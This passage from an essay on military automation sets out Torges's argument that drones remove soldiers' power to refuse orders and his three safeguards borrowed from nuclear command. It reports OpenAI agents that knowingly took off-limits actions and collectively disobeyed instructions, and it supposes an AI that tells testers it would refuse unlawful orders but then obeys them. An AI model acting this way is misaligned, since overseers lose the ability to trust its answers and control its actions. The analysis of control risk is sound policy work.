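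Torges expects automation to remove this protection from the bottom up. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft, whose crew directs several of them, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. A lead drone might then take a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide the work among the rest. If armies automated each higher level in the same way, one person at the top could eventually command a force in which nobody else could refuse.

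An enemy could hack the systems at the top of such a force, an insider could use them to stage a coup, or the AI could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of its own. The danger would grow well before all the soldiers were gone, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

Armies may automate anyway. Machines don't tire or panic, and a country whose rival has automated may feel that it has to follow.

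Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, all borrowed from nuclear command:

| Safeguard | How it works | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on orders that it can authenticate | An intruder who issues false orders |
| Containment | No single system can reach most of the force, and the systems don't all share one weakness | A hacked or faulty system that spreads its orders everywhere |
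| Soundness of command | More than one party must agree to use the force, or units can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | A genuine order that is unlawful or reckless |

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control. Torges expects them to resist soundness, because it limits what they can do and usually requires their agreement. American nuclear command fits this prediction. The president can order a launch without anyone's consent, while codes and two-officer launch crews help stop anyone else from firing a missile.

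In the Hugging Face attack, some of the agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an instruction. Authenticating orders is not enough, because a valid signature does not show that following the instruction is right.

### Soldiers who obeyed

One objection is that human soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse any man who didn't feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of roughly 500 men accepted at first, and that 10–20% avoided the shooting by the end of the day. The battalion killed about 1,500 people in that massacre.

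Even when people refuse an order, it may still be carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but he went to prison and other officers led the troops instead. In August 1991 Soviet special forces held back from storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal seems to work when the person giving the order can't easily replace those who refuse, as the officials who objected to Robodebt also found. Petrov's doubts mattered because he was the officer reporting on the satellites that night.

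Automation would make reluctant soldiers easier to replace, since a leader with enough drones that always followed orders wouldn't need to ask them. Even soldiers who would obey can restrain a leader who isn't sure they will, and software that always followed orders would remove that uncertainty.

The value of refusal therefore depends on how often people refuse, whether they decide separately, and what would replace them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that carrying out an unlawful order requires all ten units of a force.

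| Force | Chance that a given unit obeys | Chance that all ten obey |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human units that decide independently | 80% | 11% |
| Ten units that share one AI system | 80% | 80% |
| Ten units that share one AI system trained to refuse | 5% | 5% |

Human units that usually obey can still block the order if they decide independently and the order needs all of them. If nine units were enough, the order's chance of success would rise to 38%. Soldiers under the same pressure from above also may not decide independently. An AI system that was equally likely to obey would be much worse than the soldiers, but one that reliably refused unlawful orders would be better. Torges suggests refusal on legal grounds as one form of soundness, so the argument is not against military AI as such.

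Building a military AI that refuses unlawful orders would be hard. Whoever controls the software could remove the refusal with an update, much faster than anyone could change the consciences of an army. An enemy could also feed the system false evidence to make it refuse lawful orders. Testing would be difficult too, because a system can recognise that an action is off limits and take it anyway, as many of OpenAI's agents did. If an army only asked its AI whether it would obey an unlawful order, the AI could answer no and still obey one when it was given.

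The July incidents also give reason to doubt that machines would be perfectly loyal. OpenAI's agents disobeyed their instructions, but they did so together and made the wrong choice. If all of a force's drones shared software that made the same bad decision everywhere, giving each drone the freedom to refuse would not protect anyone. Limiting how far the bad decision could spread would help more. An army could run its units on separately developed systems and leave some under human crews, though it would lose some of the speed and coordination that made automation attractive.
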